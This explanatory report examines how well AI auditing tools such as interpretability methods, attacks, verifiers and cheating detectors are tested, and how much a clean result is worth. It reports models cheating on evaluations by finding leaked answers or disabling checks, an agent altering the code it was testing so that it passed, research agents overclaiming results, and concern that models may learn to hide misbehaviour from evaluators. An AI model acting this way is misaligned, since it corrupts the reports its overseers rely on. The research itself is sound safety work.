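Developers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. A study by Minder and colleagues found that this shifts the model's activations even on unrelated text, and that exaggerating the shift often reveals the planted behaviour.

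Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects its detection. They gave small models (about a billion parameters each) one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any large difference in detection should therefore come from the training method rather than from how often the quirk appears.

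An investigator using an activation oracle identified the planted quirk 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained fresh models on the quirky models' answers. These copies behaved similarly, but the success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% for models made with a more realistic method, which works the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training. In these tests the oracle could compare each model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Auditors of a commercial model may not have such a version.

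Mixing the special examples with ordinary training data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. Across eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's success rate in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. So developers can't assume that a more varied training set makes a planted behaviour a more realistic test of auditing tools.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training had left some of them answering only "yes" or "no", even when an auditor asked for a reason. An undamaged model might have revealed its rule. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to become more useful for recovering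 a model's rule when the retraining restored more of the model's general abilities.

Their own experiment gave mixed results. They planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and audited 163 of these models. The racial bias showed more in the activations of models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), while the gender bias showed less in the activations of models that had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they count against the idea that more natural models are always harder to read.

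Taylor and colleagues point out that a flaw may be harder to detect in a model deliberately trained to fool auditors than in one that developed it by accident. The second model might, for example, mention the flaw in its written reasoning.

### Tools tested on behaviours nobody planted

The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected answers from ordinary models and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a program's function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

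They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, all of which had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. None of the three improved the predictions. This held for both models they studied and for agents from three companies. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not change the result.

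Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't fit the context, such as a secret word that appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, and the tools would have had to show that the names caused the mistake. They often displayed both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The causal link was explicit in the NLA's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

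This is a serious problem for applying results from planted models to real ones, but the experiment changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover an unknown habit, whereas here it already knew the habit and a possible cause, and had to judge whether the cause was real. A tool could be useful for the first task and useless for the second. Giving agents the same prediction task on planted models would help to show whether the change in task or the origin of the behaviour explains the result.

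Interpretability tools have helped find at least one natural flaw. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA indicated that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour, as it could in the three other published cases they checked. Even if the tool was essential, a success like this gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the same audit missed.

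## Why interpretability tools and robustness tools need different tests

Researchers can sometimes check a tool's result without testing the tool itself. If a robustness tool produces an altered photo meant to fool a classifier, they can quickly run the classifier on the photo to see whether the attack worked. They have no comparable way to confirm an interpretability tool's report that a network contains no deceptive feature. Most of the difference in how researchers test the two kinds of tools comes from this, although the distinction is not exact, because a robustness tool's failure to find an attack is as hard to check as an interpretability tool's explanation.

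### Checking the output instead of the tool

| Tool | Output | How to check it | Dangerous error | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An altered input that fools the model | Run the model on it and measure the change | False alarm, if the change exceeds the limit | None beyond the check itself |
| Attack | No such input | Nothing to check | False clearance | Positive control, such as the binarization test |
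| Verifier | A counterexample | Run it on the deployed network | False alarm, if it works only on one machine | None beyond the check itself |
| Verifier | A claimed proof | A separate program checks the steps, if the verifier wrote them out | False clearance | Positive control with hidden counterexamples |
| Interpretability tool | A feature or a cause | No direct check, only tests of what it predicts | False alarm | Negative control, such as a model with random weights |
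| Interpretability tool | No feature | Nothing to check | False clearance | Positive control with a planted feature or behaviour |

An explanation is easier to check when it leads to a prediction, because the user can test the prediction by editing the input, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the parameters in the randomNum case. A successful edit confirms that prediction but does not test the rest of the explanation, such as which parts of the network carried the names' influence.

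Robustness tools also have a clearer standard of correctness. Before an attack or a verifier runs, everyone can agree that the model fails if it gives a wrong label to an input within the limit. Explanations often have no agreed definition of an error. In the credit model example, two reasonable conventions divided the points between salary and age differently, and a tester has to choose one before either answer can be wrong. Names for features are even less precise, because two people can read the same texts and disagree about whether "refusal" is a fair description.

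Positive controls are also harder to build for interpretability tools. The binarization test keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, so the attack runs on almost the same model as in the real evaluation. Planting a behaviour for an interpretability tool to find requires retraining the model, and Szablewski and colleagues found that the retraining method strongly affects how often a tool succeeds.

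Negative controls matter less for attacks than for interpretability tools. Running an attack on a perfectly robust model to see whether it returns false adversarial examples is of little use, because anyone can check each example it returns. An interpretability tool needs the negative control because its false alarms look like findings, as the "Stark" feature in a random network did. Developers who want to rely on an interpretability tool therefore usually have to test it for both false alarms and misses, but they can test an attack mainly for misses.

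### How carmakers grade their tools

Carmakers already have a procedure for deciding how much to test a tool. ISO 26262 is the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes requirements for "confidence in the use of software tools". Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe the procedure under the standard's first edition. For each use of a tool, an assessor asks two questions:

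- Could a failure of the tool put a safety-related fault into the product?
- Could a failure of the tool leave a safety-related fault undetected?

If both answers are no, the tool has no impact on safety. Otherwise the assessor lists what could go wrong and estimates whether the developers would prevent or notice it. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the three grades for this estimate, which combine with the impact as follows:

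| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that someone would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | not needed | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Anything lower | 3 |

Level 1 is the best tool confidence level. According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, tools at levels 2 and 3 need formal qualification, which can involve extensive tests of the tool itself.

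In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues apply the procedure to a set of tools for testing a car's software. If the compiler mistranslates the product's code, the tests will very likely fail and someone will notice. If it mistranslates the test program, a faulty product may pass. It can be just as bad if the tool that measures coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised, overstates it. A fault can then go undetected in code that the tests never ran, much as an adversarial example can go undetected when the attack used to search for it is broken and returns nothing.

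They also graded a real set of 37 tools for developing car software. Under the existing process, 11 would have needed qualification. The team then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as having someone read a log of the compiler's commands, and only one tool still needed qualification. Four of the five authors worked for Validas, which had developed software for this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in a good result. But the reduction can be explained without reference to the company's software, because an easy check of a tool's output can replace a laborious test of the tool. Subtracting the original photo from the altered one is a check of this kind.

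### An attack, a verifier and an explanation on the same scale

ISO 26262 does not address how well a vehicle's systems perform when they work as designed, so it may not cover a network that runs correctly but misreads a road sign. Its two questions still make sense for diagnostic tools.

The answer to the first is usually no, because most diagnostic tools only read the model. There are exceptions, such as a developer who edits a model because of what an SAE seemed to show. The answer to the second is yes whenever a decision to release the model depends on the report. The level then depends on whether anyone would catch the tool's error. The standard's grades have no numbers attached, so the ratings in this table are judgements that another assessor could dispute:

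| Output | Safeguard | Chance of catching a tool error | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack finds an altered input | Someone reruns the model and measures the change | High | 1 |
| Attack finds nothing | None | Low | 3 |
| Attack finds nothing | The attack passes the binarization test | Medium | 2 |
| Verifier finds a counterexample | Someone runs it on the deployed network | High | 1 |
| Verifier claims a proof | None | Low | 3 |
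| Verifier claims a proof | The verifier passes tests with hidden counterexamples | Medium | 2 |
| Verifier claims a proof | A separate program checks every step | High | 1 |
| Explanation names a cause | Someone edits the input and the answer changes as predicted | Medium | 2 |
| Explanation reports no feature | None | Low | 3 |

The same attack code gets level 1 when a developer uses it to look for weaknesses and level 3 when used to report robust accuracy. Slotosch and colleagues give a tool the worst level among its uses, so an attack library that serves both purposes would need qualification.

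A flawed evaluation can pass the binarization test, and a verifier with serious bugs can pass a set of hidden counterexamples, so passing either test is not enough to raise a clean result to level 1. Checking a written-out proof is much stronger, but the result then depends on the checker being correct, and the checker has to allow for rounding on the chip that runs the network.

The rating is hardest to improve when a search for a feature finds nothing. Tests with planted behaviours could justify a medium rating, but only for flaws that resemble the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely natural flaws resemble them. The rating levels also don't account for how common the flaw was to begin with, which affects how strongly a clean result suggests that the flaw is absent.

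Slotosch and colleagues suggest running a second, independently developed tool as a general remedy. They warn that the two tools may still share a component, as when two compilers are built on the same commercial parser. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had this problem because both used auto_LiRPA.

### Aviation's rules and the option of qualifying only a checker

Aviation uses five qualification levels instead of three. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, determines which level a tool needs, and a companion document, DO-330, lists what the tool's developers must do to reach it. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts this as one way of meeting its rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). According to Rapita Systems, which supplies tools to the industry, a tool needs qualification when it does work that DO-178C requires and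 nobody verifies its output.

The level depends on how critical the software is and on what the tool could do wrong. For the most critical software, a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software needs level 1, the strictest. A tool that can only miss an error needs level 5, or level 4 if its results also allow the developers to drop other checks. Slotosch and colleagues point out that, unlike in the car standard, the level does not fall if a later step would catch the tool's mistake.

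Aviation rules are therefore much more lenient about a tool that misses an error than about one that inserts an error, whereas ISO 26262 treats both as affecting safety. Leniency is reasonable if several other checks would probably find the same error. It would be a poor fit for AI diagnostic tools, because their worst mistake is to clear a flawed model, and there may be no other way to find the flaw. The distinction between levels 4 and 5 would still be useful, because a company that cancels its manual tests after an SAE search finds nothing relies on the SAE far more than a company that does both.

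Other industries could adopt DO-330. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, says it can be used in any domain, as long as each industry defines its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification.

Qualifying a complicated tool is expensive, so Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated an alternative for NASA in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017). They used a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a system can never violate a stated requirement. The model checker wrote a certificate for each proof, and a separate program checked the certificate. They asked whether qualifying only the checking program would be enough. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report that checking certificates this way was feasible for a model checker called Kind 2. They also prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself,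 so developers can take either route.

Neural-network verifiers could follow the same plan because they also prove exact statements. Most interpretability tools could not, because a certificate needs a precise statement, and "this model has no deceptive feature" is too vague.

### Attack libraries that have stopped changing

Attacks used to test robustness have to work against an opponent, which interpretability tools usually don't. When someone publishes a new kind of defence, existing attacks may fail against it for reasons unrelated to robustness. A new defence does not make SHAP's scores for a loan model less accurate. An interpretability tool faces an opponent only when the model has learned to hide something, as in some auditing games.

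Attack software also has to keep working with new versions of PyTorch and other frameworks. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined whether its maintainers keep up. They started with 11 well-known tools, screened 334 other candidates on GitHub, and ended up with 28. They counted a tool as active if someone had changed the main version of its code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining one, PromptBench, had archived it, which makes the code read-only.

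The paper estimates that half of such projects become inactive within 40.6 months of the first change to their code, but elsewhere it gives a median of 34.7 months. The figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably runs only to the last change, while the higher one includes the 180-day wait before a project counts as inactive.

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that inactive tools can still be usable. AutoAttack is inactive, and its code last changed in 2023, but Zhou and colleagues still used it to confirm that their planted counterexamples were well hidden. A fixed package of attacks also makes results from different years comparable. The package's age becomes a problem when a defence masks its gradients in a way the package does not handle, or when a new framework version changes something the code relies on.

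Activity doesn't guarantee correct code either. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is by far the busiest of the five active projects, with 109 contributors, but its version of APGD was the weak one in the comparison with AdvLib. Popularity is also a poor guide. CleverHans is inactive, yet it has the most GitHub stars of the 28, with more than 6,400. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again.

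Much of the maintenance has little to do with inventing attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues found 320 problem reports and proposed changes that mentioned an API, the set of commands through which one program uses another. Half of the resolved ones took less than five days, but a few stayed open so long that the average was 54 days. Coverage is also uneven, with only three of the 28 tools made mainly for large language models.

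Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording exactly which software produced a result: the release or individual code change, the date, the framework version, the other software installed, the settings and whether the project was still active. A tool's name alone is not enough, as the successive versions of the defence Sabre showed.

The 28 projects include no interpretability libraries, so the study cannot show that robustness tools go out of date faster than interpretability tools. Changes to frameworks may cause more trouble for interpretability libraries. An attack usually needs only the model's output and the gradient, while a library that reads activations also depends on details such as what each layer returns, which changed in version 4.54 of the transformers library.

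### Bugs in the software underneath

Interpretability tools and robustness tools both inherit bugs from the libraries that run the models. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 313 bug fixes that developers made during 2024 in two of these libraries, Hugging Face's transformers and vLLM. The bug crashed the program in 169 cases, while in 120 the program kept running and did something wrong, which is more dangerous for anyone using it to examine a model.

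The transformers library has 6,897 automatic tests and vLLM has 851, not counting duplicates and placeholders. But the tests caught only 14 of the 230 bugs in transformers when the bugs first entered the code. This probably understates how well the tests work, because a mistake caught before the code is published rarely needs a bug fix later. Still, passing the tests is weak evidence that a new version is free of bugs.

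Jiang and colleagues ran the tests on 139 of the transformers bugs to find out why they had escaped:

| Why the tests missed the bug | Share | Number of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| No test ran the faulty function | 32.4% | 45 |
| Tests ran the function, but not in the situation that triggers the bug | 41.7% | 58 |
| Tests ran the faulty code and did not notice the wrong result | 25.9% | 36 |

The first two groups need more tests. The third needs a better test oracle, and it contains the errors that matter most for interpretability. For example, the language model MBart multiplies each token's vector by a constant. A function that resizes the vocabulary replaced MBart's special table of vectors with an ordinary one, which removed the multiplication. The test still passed because it checked only the table's shape and some basic properties. The missing constant in a rewritten Gemma model is the same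 kind of mistake.

Developers can test a program without specifying the correct output by comparing its output with another program's. About 21% of vLLM's tests work this way, often with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Jiang and colleagues warn that if transformers is wrong, vLLM may copy the error and still pass. The recommended TransformerLens check compares a copied model with Hugging Face's original and has the same limit. The two may agree with each other and still differ from the model as its developer trained it.

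A bug that makes the library compute the model incorrectly does less harm to a successful attack than to an explanation. An auditor can check the attack by sending the altered input to the deployed system and seeing whether the system fails. The auditor can check an explanation against the deployed system only if it predicts something that can be tested there.

### Interpretability experiments that do not run

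Interpretability researchers often write new code for each study, so testing the shared libraries is not enough. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called MechEvalAgent that tests whole projects. It reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and checks whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

The evaluation covered 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten by repeating known studies and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were public code from human researchers. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which covers whether the code and results support the conclusions.

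Several failures involved a circuit, meaning a set of components that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. In one project, an AI agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which was the project's own negative control, but the research agent still claimed the circuit was important. A third project reported a correlation of 0.66, which became 0.72 when MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not disclose this. The error made the result look worse, but a reader of the report could not have known whether it weakened or strengthened the result.

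The human projects had problems too. One repository, for a method of removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments. Another had a file that would not open because it was missing some closing brackets. These faults don't show that the published findings are wrong, but they prevent outsiders from checking them fully.

The 90% figure overstates how much of this research is unsound. A project counted as failing a check if it failed in any of three runs, and a single failed check was enough to put it in the 90%. Two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so the overall rate is not an estimate for published research. The agents had also corrected many of their programming errors in later steps.

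Bai and colleagues asked human experts to apply the same checklist. The experts identified 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the experts had missed. But only one expert examined each project, and all three experts had co-written the paper. In early runs, the agent sometimes altered the code it was supposed to test so that the code would pass, and the team had to restrict its access to the files.

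Agreement with the experts was above 80% for the full agent, which could run the code, but only about 45% on average for versions that could only read the report or the code. A reviewer who reads an interpretability paper carefully may therefore miss errors that running the experiment would reveal. Fort also had to run code to discover that an attack had exceeded its limit, but in that case measuring the altered images would have been enough.

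### No direct comparison of the effort

No published study appears to have measured the work of testing both families of tools. The nearest figures describe different jobs, so they don't show which family takes less work to test. The experts in the MechEvalAgent study averaged 2.2 hours on each project, and often spent more than 3.35 hours on the human ones, but that time covers an entire research project. For attacks, Carlini and colleagues give only a ratio between the time spent re-implementing defences and the time spent testing them.

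Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools by licence, type of maker, intended target, intended user and format, but not by how thoroughly anyone had tested them. The auditors they interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own, and outsiders may never see or test those tools.

In a fair comparison, researchers would plant the same number of bugs in an attack library and an interpretability library, give both to testers of similar skill, and record how many bugs the testers found and how long they took.

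## How much a clean result is worth

A safety assessment often ends with a clean result, such as an attack that finds no adversarial example, a verifier that reports a proof, or a search that finds no harmful feature. Each should lower the estimated chance of a flaw, but how much depends on how likely it is that the tool was working.

### The general argument

1. The safety assessment rests on the tool's report.
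2. The report is evidence about the model only so far as the tool works.
3. The model's opacity removes the usual ways of noticing that the tool does not work.
4. Evidence about the tool is therefore part of the evidence about the model.

Assessments differ in how much they rely on a clean result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. A company that also runs its model in a sealed environment relies less on the tool, because the environment limits the damage from anything the tool missed.

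A clean report is evidence that a model is sound only if a flawed model would probably have produced a different report. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety arguments, requires evidence that discriminates between a claim and its counterclaim. A program that prints "no flaw found" for every model provides no such evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in an overall claim by multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim, so ten supporting claims at 95% each give only about 60%. If one of them is that the tool works, doubt about the tool lowers the total as much as equal doubt about any other supporting claim.

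People usually notice a broken instrument because they know roughly what it should read. A cook distrusts a kitchen scale that shows 50 grams for a full bag of flour. Nobody has a similar sense of what diagnostic software should report about a network with a trillion weights. Some wrong reports are obvious, like Sabre's impossible accuracy figures, but most are not.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real tools. Suppose 10% of models have a certain flaw. A working tool finds it in 90% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. A broken tool reports every model as clean.

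If 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw, a tool that is certain to be working might miss 10 of them and correctly clear 855 of the other 900. Then 10 of its 865 clean results are wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has the flaw from 10% to about 1.2%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tool is broken. In 800 of 1,000 assessments it works, and it clears 8 flawed models and 684 sound ones. In the other 200 it clears all 20 flawed models and all 180 sound ones. That makes 28 wrong clearances out of 892, so the chance of a flaw after a clean result is 3.1%.

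Broken tools cause 20 of those 28 mistakes. If a working tool found 99% of flaws instead of 90%, the chance would fall only to 2.4%.

### Repeating the run

An assessor who is unsure about a clean result might run the tool again. Suppose that the runs are independent as long as the tool works. After n clean runs, the chance of a flaw is:

P(flaw) = 0.1 · A / (0.1 · A + 0.9 · B)

A = 0.8 · 0.1ⁿ + 0.2

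B = 0.8 · 0.95ⁿ + 0.2

A is the probability of n clean results on a flawed model, and B is the same probability for a sound one.

| Clean runs | Chance of a flaw, tool surely works | Chance of a flaw, tool may be broken | Chance that the tool is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 2.6% | 26% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 3.2% | 32% |
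| 20 | below 0.001% | 4.4% | 44% |

The chance that the model is flawed is lowest after two clean results and then rises, because a working tool should occasionally raise a false alarm even on a sound model. A working tool gives 20 clean results in a row on a sound model only 36% of the time, while a broken tool always does. A long clean record therefore suggests that the tool is broken, in which case its results provide no information about the model.

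In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues describe the same effect in police line-ups. They start from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect regardless of guilt. No number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

Gunn and colleagues also give a software example. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the error rate to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could flip one bit of the program and make it accept every number. They assume that such a bit exists and estimate a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ chance that it flips in a program that stays in memory for a month. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it.

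A critical blog post with the same main title, *Too good to be true*, accepts most of this but disputes that many agreeing witnesses could be no better than a random guess. It suggests that the result may depend heavily on an assumption of independence. That assumption is doubtful for witnesses, but a bug that makes a program print "clean" every time fits the paper's model well.

The rise in the table also depends on assumptions. Many diagnostic tools are deterministic, so a second run would give the same result and the chance of a flaw would stay at 3.1%. If a working tool never raised false alarms, the chance would level off at about 2.2%. Repetition cannot bring the chance of a flaw close to zero as long as the same fault affects every run.

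Evaluators similarly worry that models could learn to hide misbehaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol openly misbehaved, including by cheating on tests. This reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

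### What one positive control adds

In the example, a positive control, which tests the tool on a model with a planted flaw, is more informative than any number of extra clean runs. A working tool finds the planted flaw 90% of the time, and a broken one never does. Finding it once therefore rules out this kind of fault, and a clean result on the real model again lowers the chance of a flaw to 1.2%.

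A failed control also suggests that the tool is broken. In 1,000 such tests, the 800 working tools would miss the planted flaw 80 times and the 200 broken ones would miss it 200 times, so the tool would be broken in 200 of the 280 failures, or 71%. An assessor who ran the tool on the real model anyway would learn very little from a clean result, which would leave the chance of a flaw at 7.7%. A second failed control would raise the chance of a broken tool to 96%.

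A successful control rules out only faults in the tool that would also have hidden the planted flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool finds planted flaws but always misses natural ones. A tool with this fault could pass any number of controls, so a clean result on the real model would leave the chance of a flaw at 2.2%, instead of the 1.2% it would be without this possibility. This is a realistic concern for interpretability tools, because how researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects whether a tool finds it.

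Using natural examples avoids part of this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a program that searches its test records for cheating by the model. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers ran this program on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how often it misses one. It could still miss kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed.

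### Faults in real assessments

Faulty testing software has affected government evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests, among other things, how well AI agents repair software and solve security problems, and it uses code to score the results. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search of CAISI's past test records for tasks that models had solved in unintended ways.

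CAISI found that a task's configuration file accidentally contained the solution string and that agents had found it there. In other cases, the scoring code passed invalid solutions. One model had to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it disabled the check instead. The scoring code accepted this because it required only that the software's tests pass.

The table shows how often the search found a successful solution of this kind:

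| Benchmark | Unintended solution | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security puzzles | Finding the answer online | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Looking up a later version of the code | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Passing the tests without a real repair | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version, security tasks | Producing the required effect by the wrong method | at least 4.8% |

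Most of the shares are small, but the highest comes from a benchmark with only 15 tasks, where several models exploited the same loopholes. One faulty task out of 15 can change a model's score by almost 7 percentage points.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists the remedies. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In security tests, agents can install software packages but can visit only approved sites. CAISI also recommends deleting files that reveal a solution, adding scoring checks hidden from the agent, and stating the rules clearly in the task. In its own instructions, CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up the Cybench answers.

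The search itself relied on AI models, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. Several models read each record and rated their confidence that it contained cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. The models also gave the numbers of the suspicious messages so that people could look them up, and CAISI's staff confirmed every successful case in the table. When the models cleared a record, the staff had no suspicious messages to check, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

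So the review tool also needs testing. CAISI, AISI and other evaluators later worked together on a guide to such tools, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Its open questions include how many examples are enough to validate a tool, how much a tool's output varies between runs, and how its reliability changes as the records get longer.

The faults that CAISI found make models look more capable than they are, which would cause a false alarm in a test for dangerous abilities. Errors that make models look less capable could give a false clearance. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI once ran a security test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. A model that fails such a test might still have the ability being tested. Running a known solution through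 the test first would have exposed the mistake.

Some faults reverse a result. *Position* (2026), a paper on why evaluation scores go out of date, describes a 3,700-line program for testing AI agents. Two parts of the program interpreted the same result differently, so the program silently recorded every failed script as a success. A safety test with a bug like this would report that every model had passed.

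Discovering a fault can also change a published assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its safeguards when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that it was more likely to have other similar problems it did not know about. The missing safeguard was a filter rather than a diagnostic tool, but the same reasoning applies when a diagnostic tool turns out to be broken.

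### Tools that only suggest hypotheses

A defender of interpretability tools could reply that the tools only suggest hypotheses. If an SAE feature suggests that a model is biased, the researcher tests the model for bias, so a broken tool wastes the researcher's time but does not lead to a false conclusion.

An unreliable tool can still be useful when someone tests its positive findings. When a natural language autoencoder gave researchers a lead about Claude Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language, they could check it against the training data.

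Researchers can check a tool's suggestions by testing them, but a clean result gives them no hypothesis to test, and they may stop looking. Some assessments also use these tools for more than suggesting hypotheses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "interpretability-based investigation of failures" as one kind of evidence for a safety argument, alongside empirical tests and attempts to make the model fail. A developer who uses interpretability this way needs evidence that the tool works.

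### Whether a second tool would catch the error

Another response is to use several tools and rely on their agreement. In the worked example, suppose an assessor has two tools, each with a 20% chance of being broken. If their faults are unrelated, two clean results lower the chance of a flaw to 0.9%. If the tools always break together, perhaps because they share a library, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did, the chance of a flaw is 2.4%, the same as after running one tool twice.

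Tools can also fail together without sharing any code. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent faults would explain.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages that passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the faults were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

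Combining the programs still helped a lot. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Agreement between separately written tools is therefore useful evidence, though weaker than it would be if their faults were independent.

Majority voting is the wrong rule for some diagnostic tools. If one of three attacks finds an adversarial example, the assessor should check it even if the other two find nothing. A second tool is also less useful if it is based on the same mistaken idea as the first. Two benchmarks with the same wrong definition of a correct explanation would agree, just as the 48 programs failed together where the specification was unclear.

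### Whether behavioural tests are enough

Since a model harms people through what it does, a developer might test only its behaviour and ignore its internal workings. This approach has some support, because the three most successful tools in AuditBench only sampled text from the model, and a harmful answer proves that the model can produce one.

But behavioural tests run on software too, as CAISI's faults show, and their results can depend heavily on how evaluators score them. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by the time people need, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures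 a robust measurement.

A clean behavioural test also covers only the situations that the evaluators tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise treats any single test of a capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to get results from a model.

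In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind based this argument on the model's poor performance on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in actual use.

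The stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not shown that the model was doing its best. The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe, and they had little contact with DeepMind, so they may have been stricter than another team. They conclude that tests of a black-box model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes decision to deploy it.

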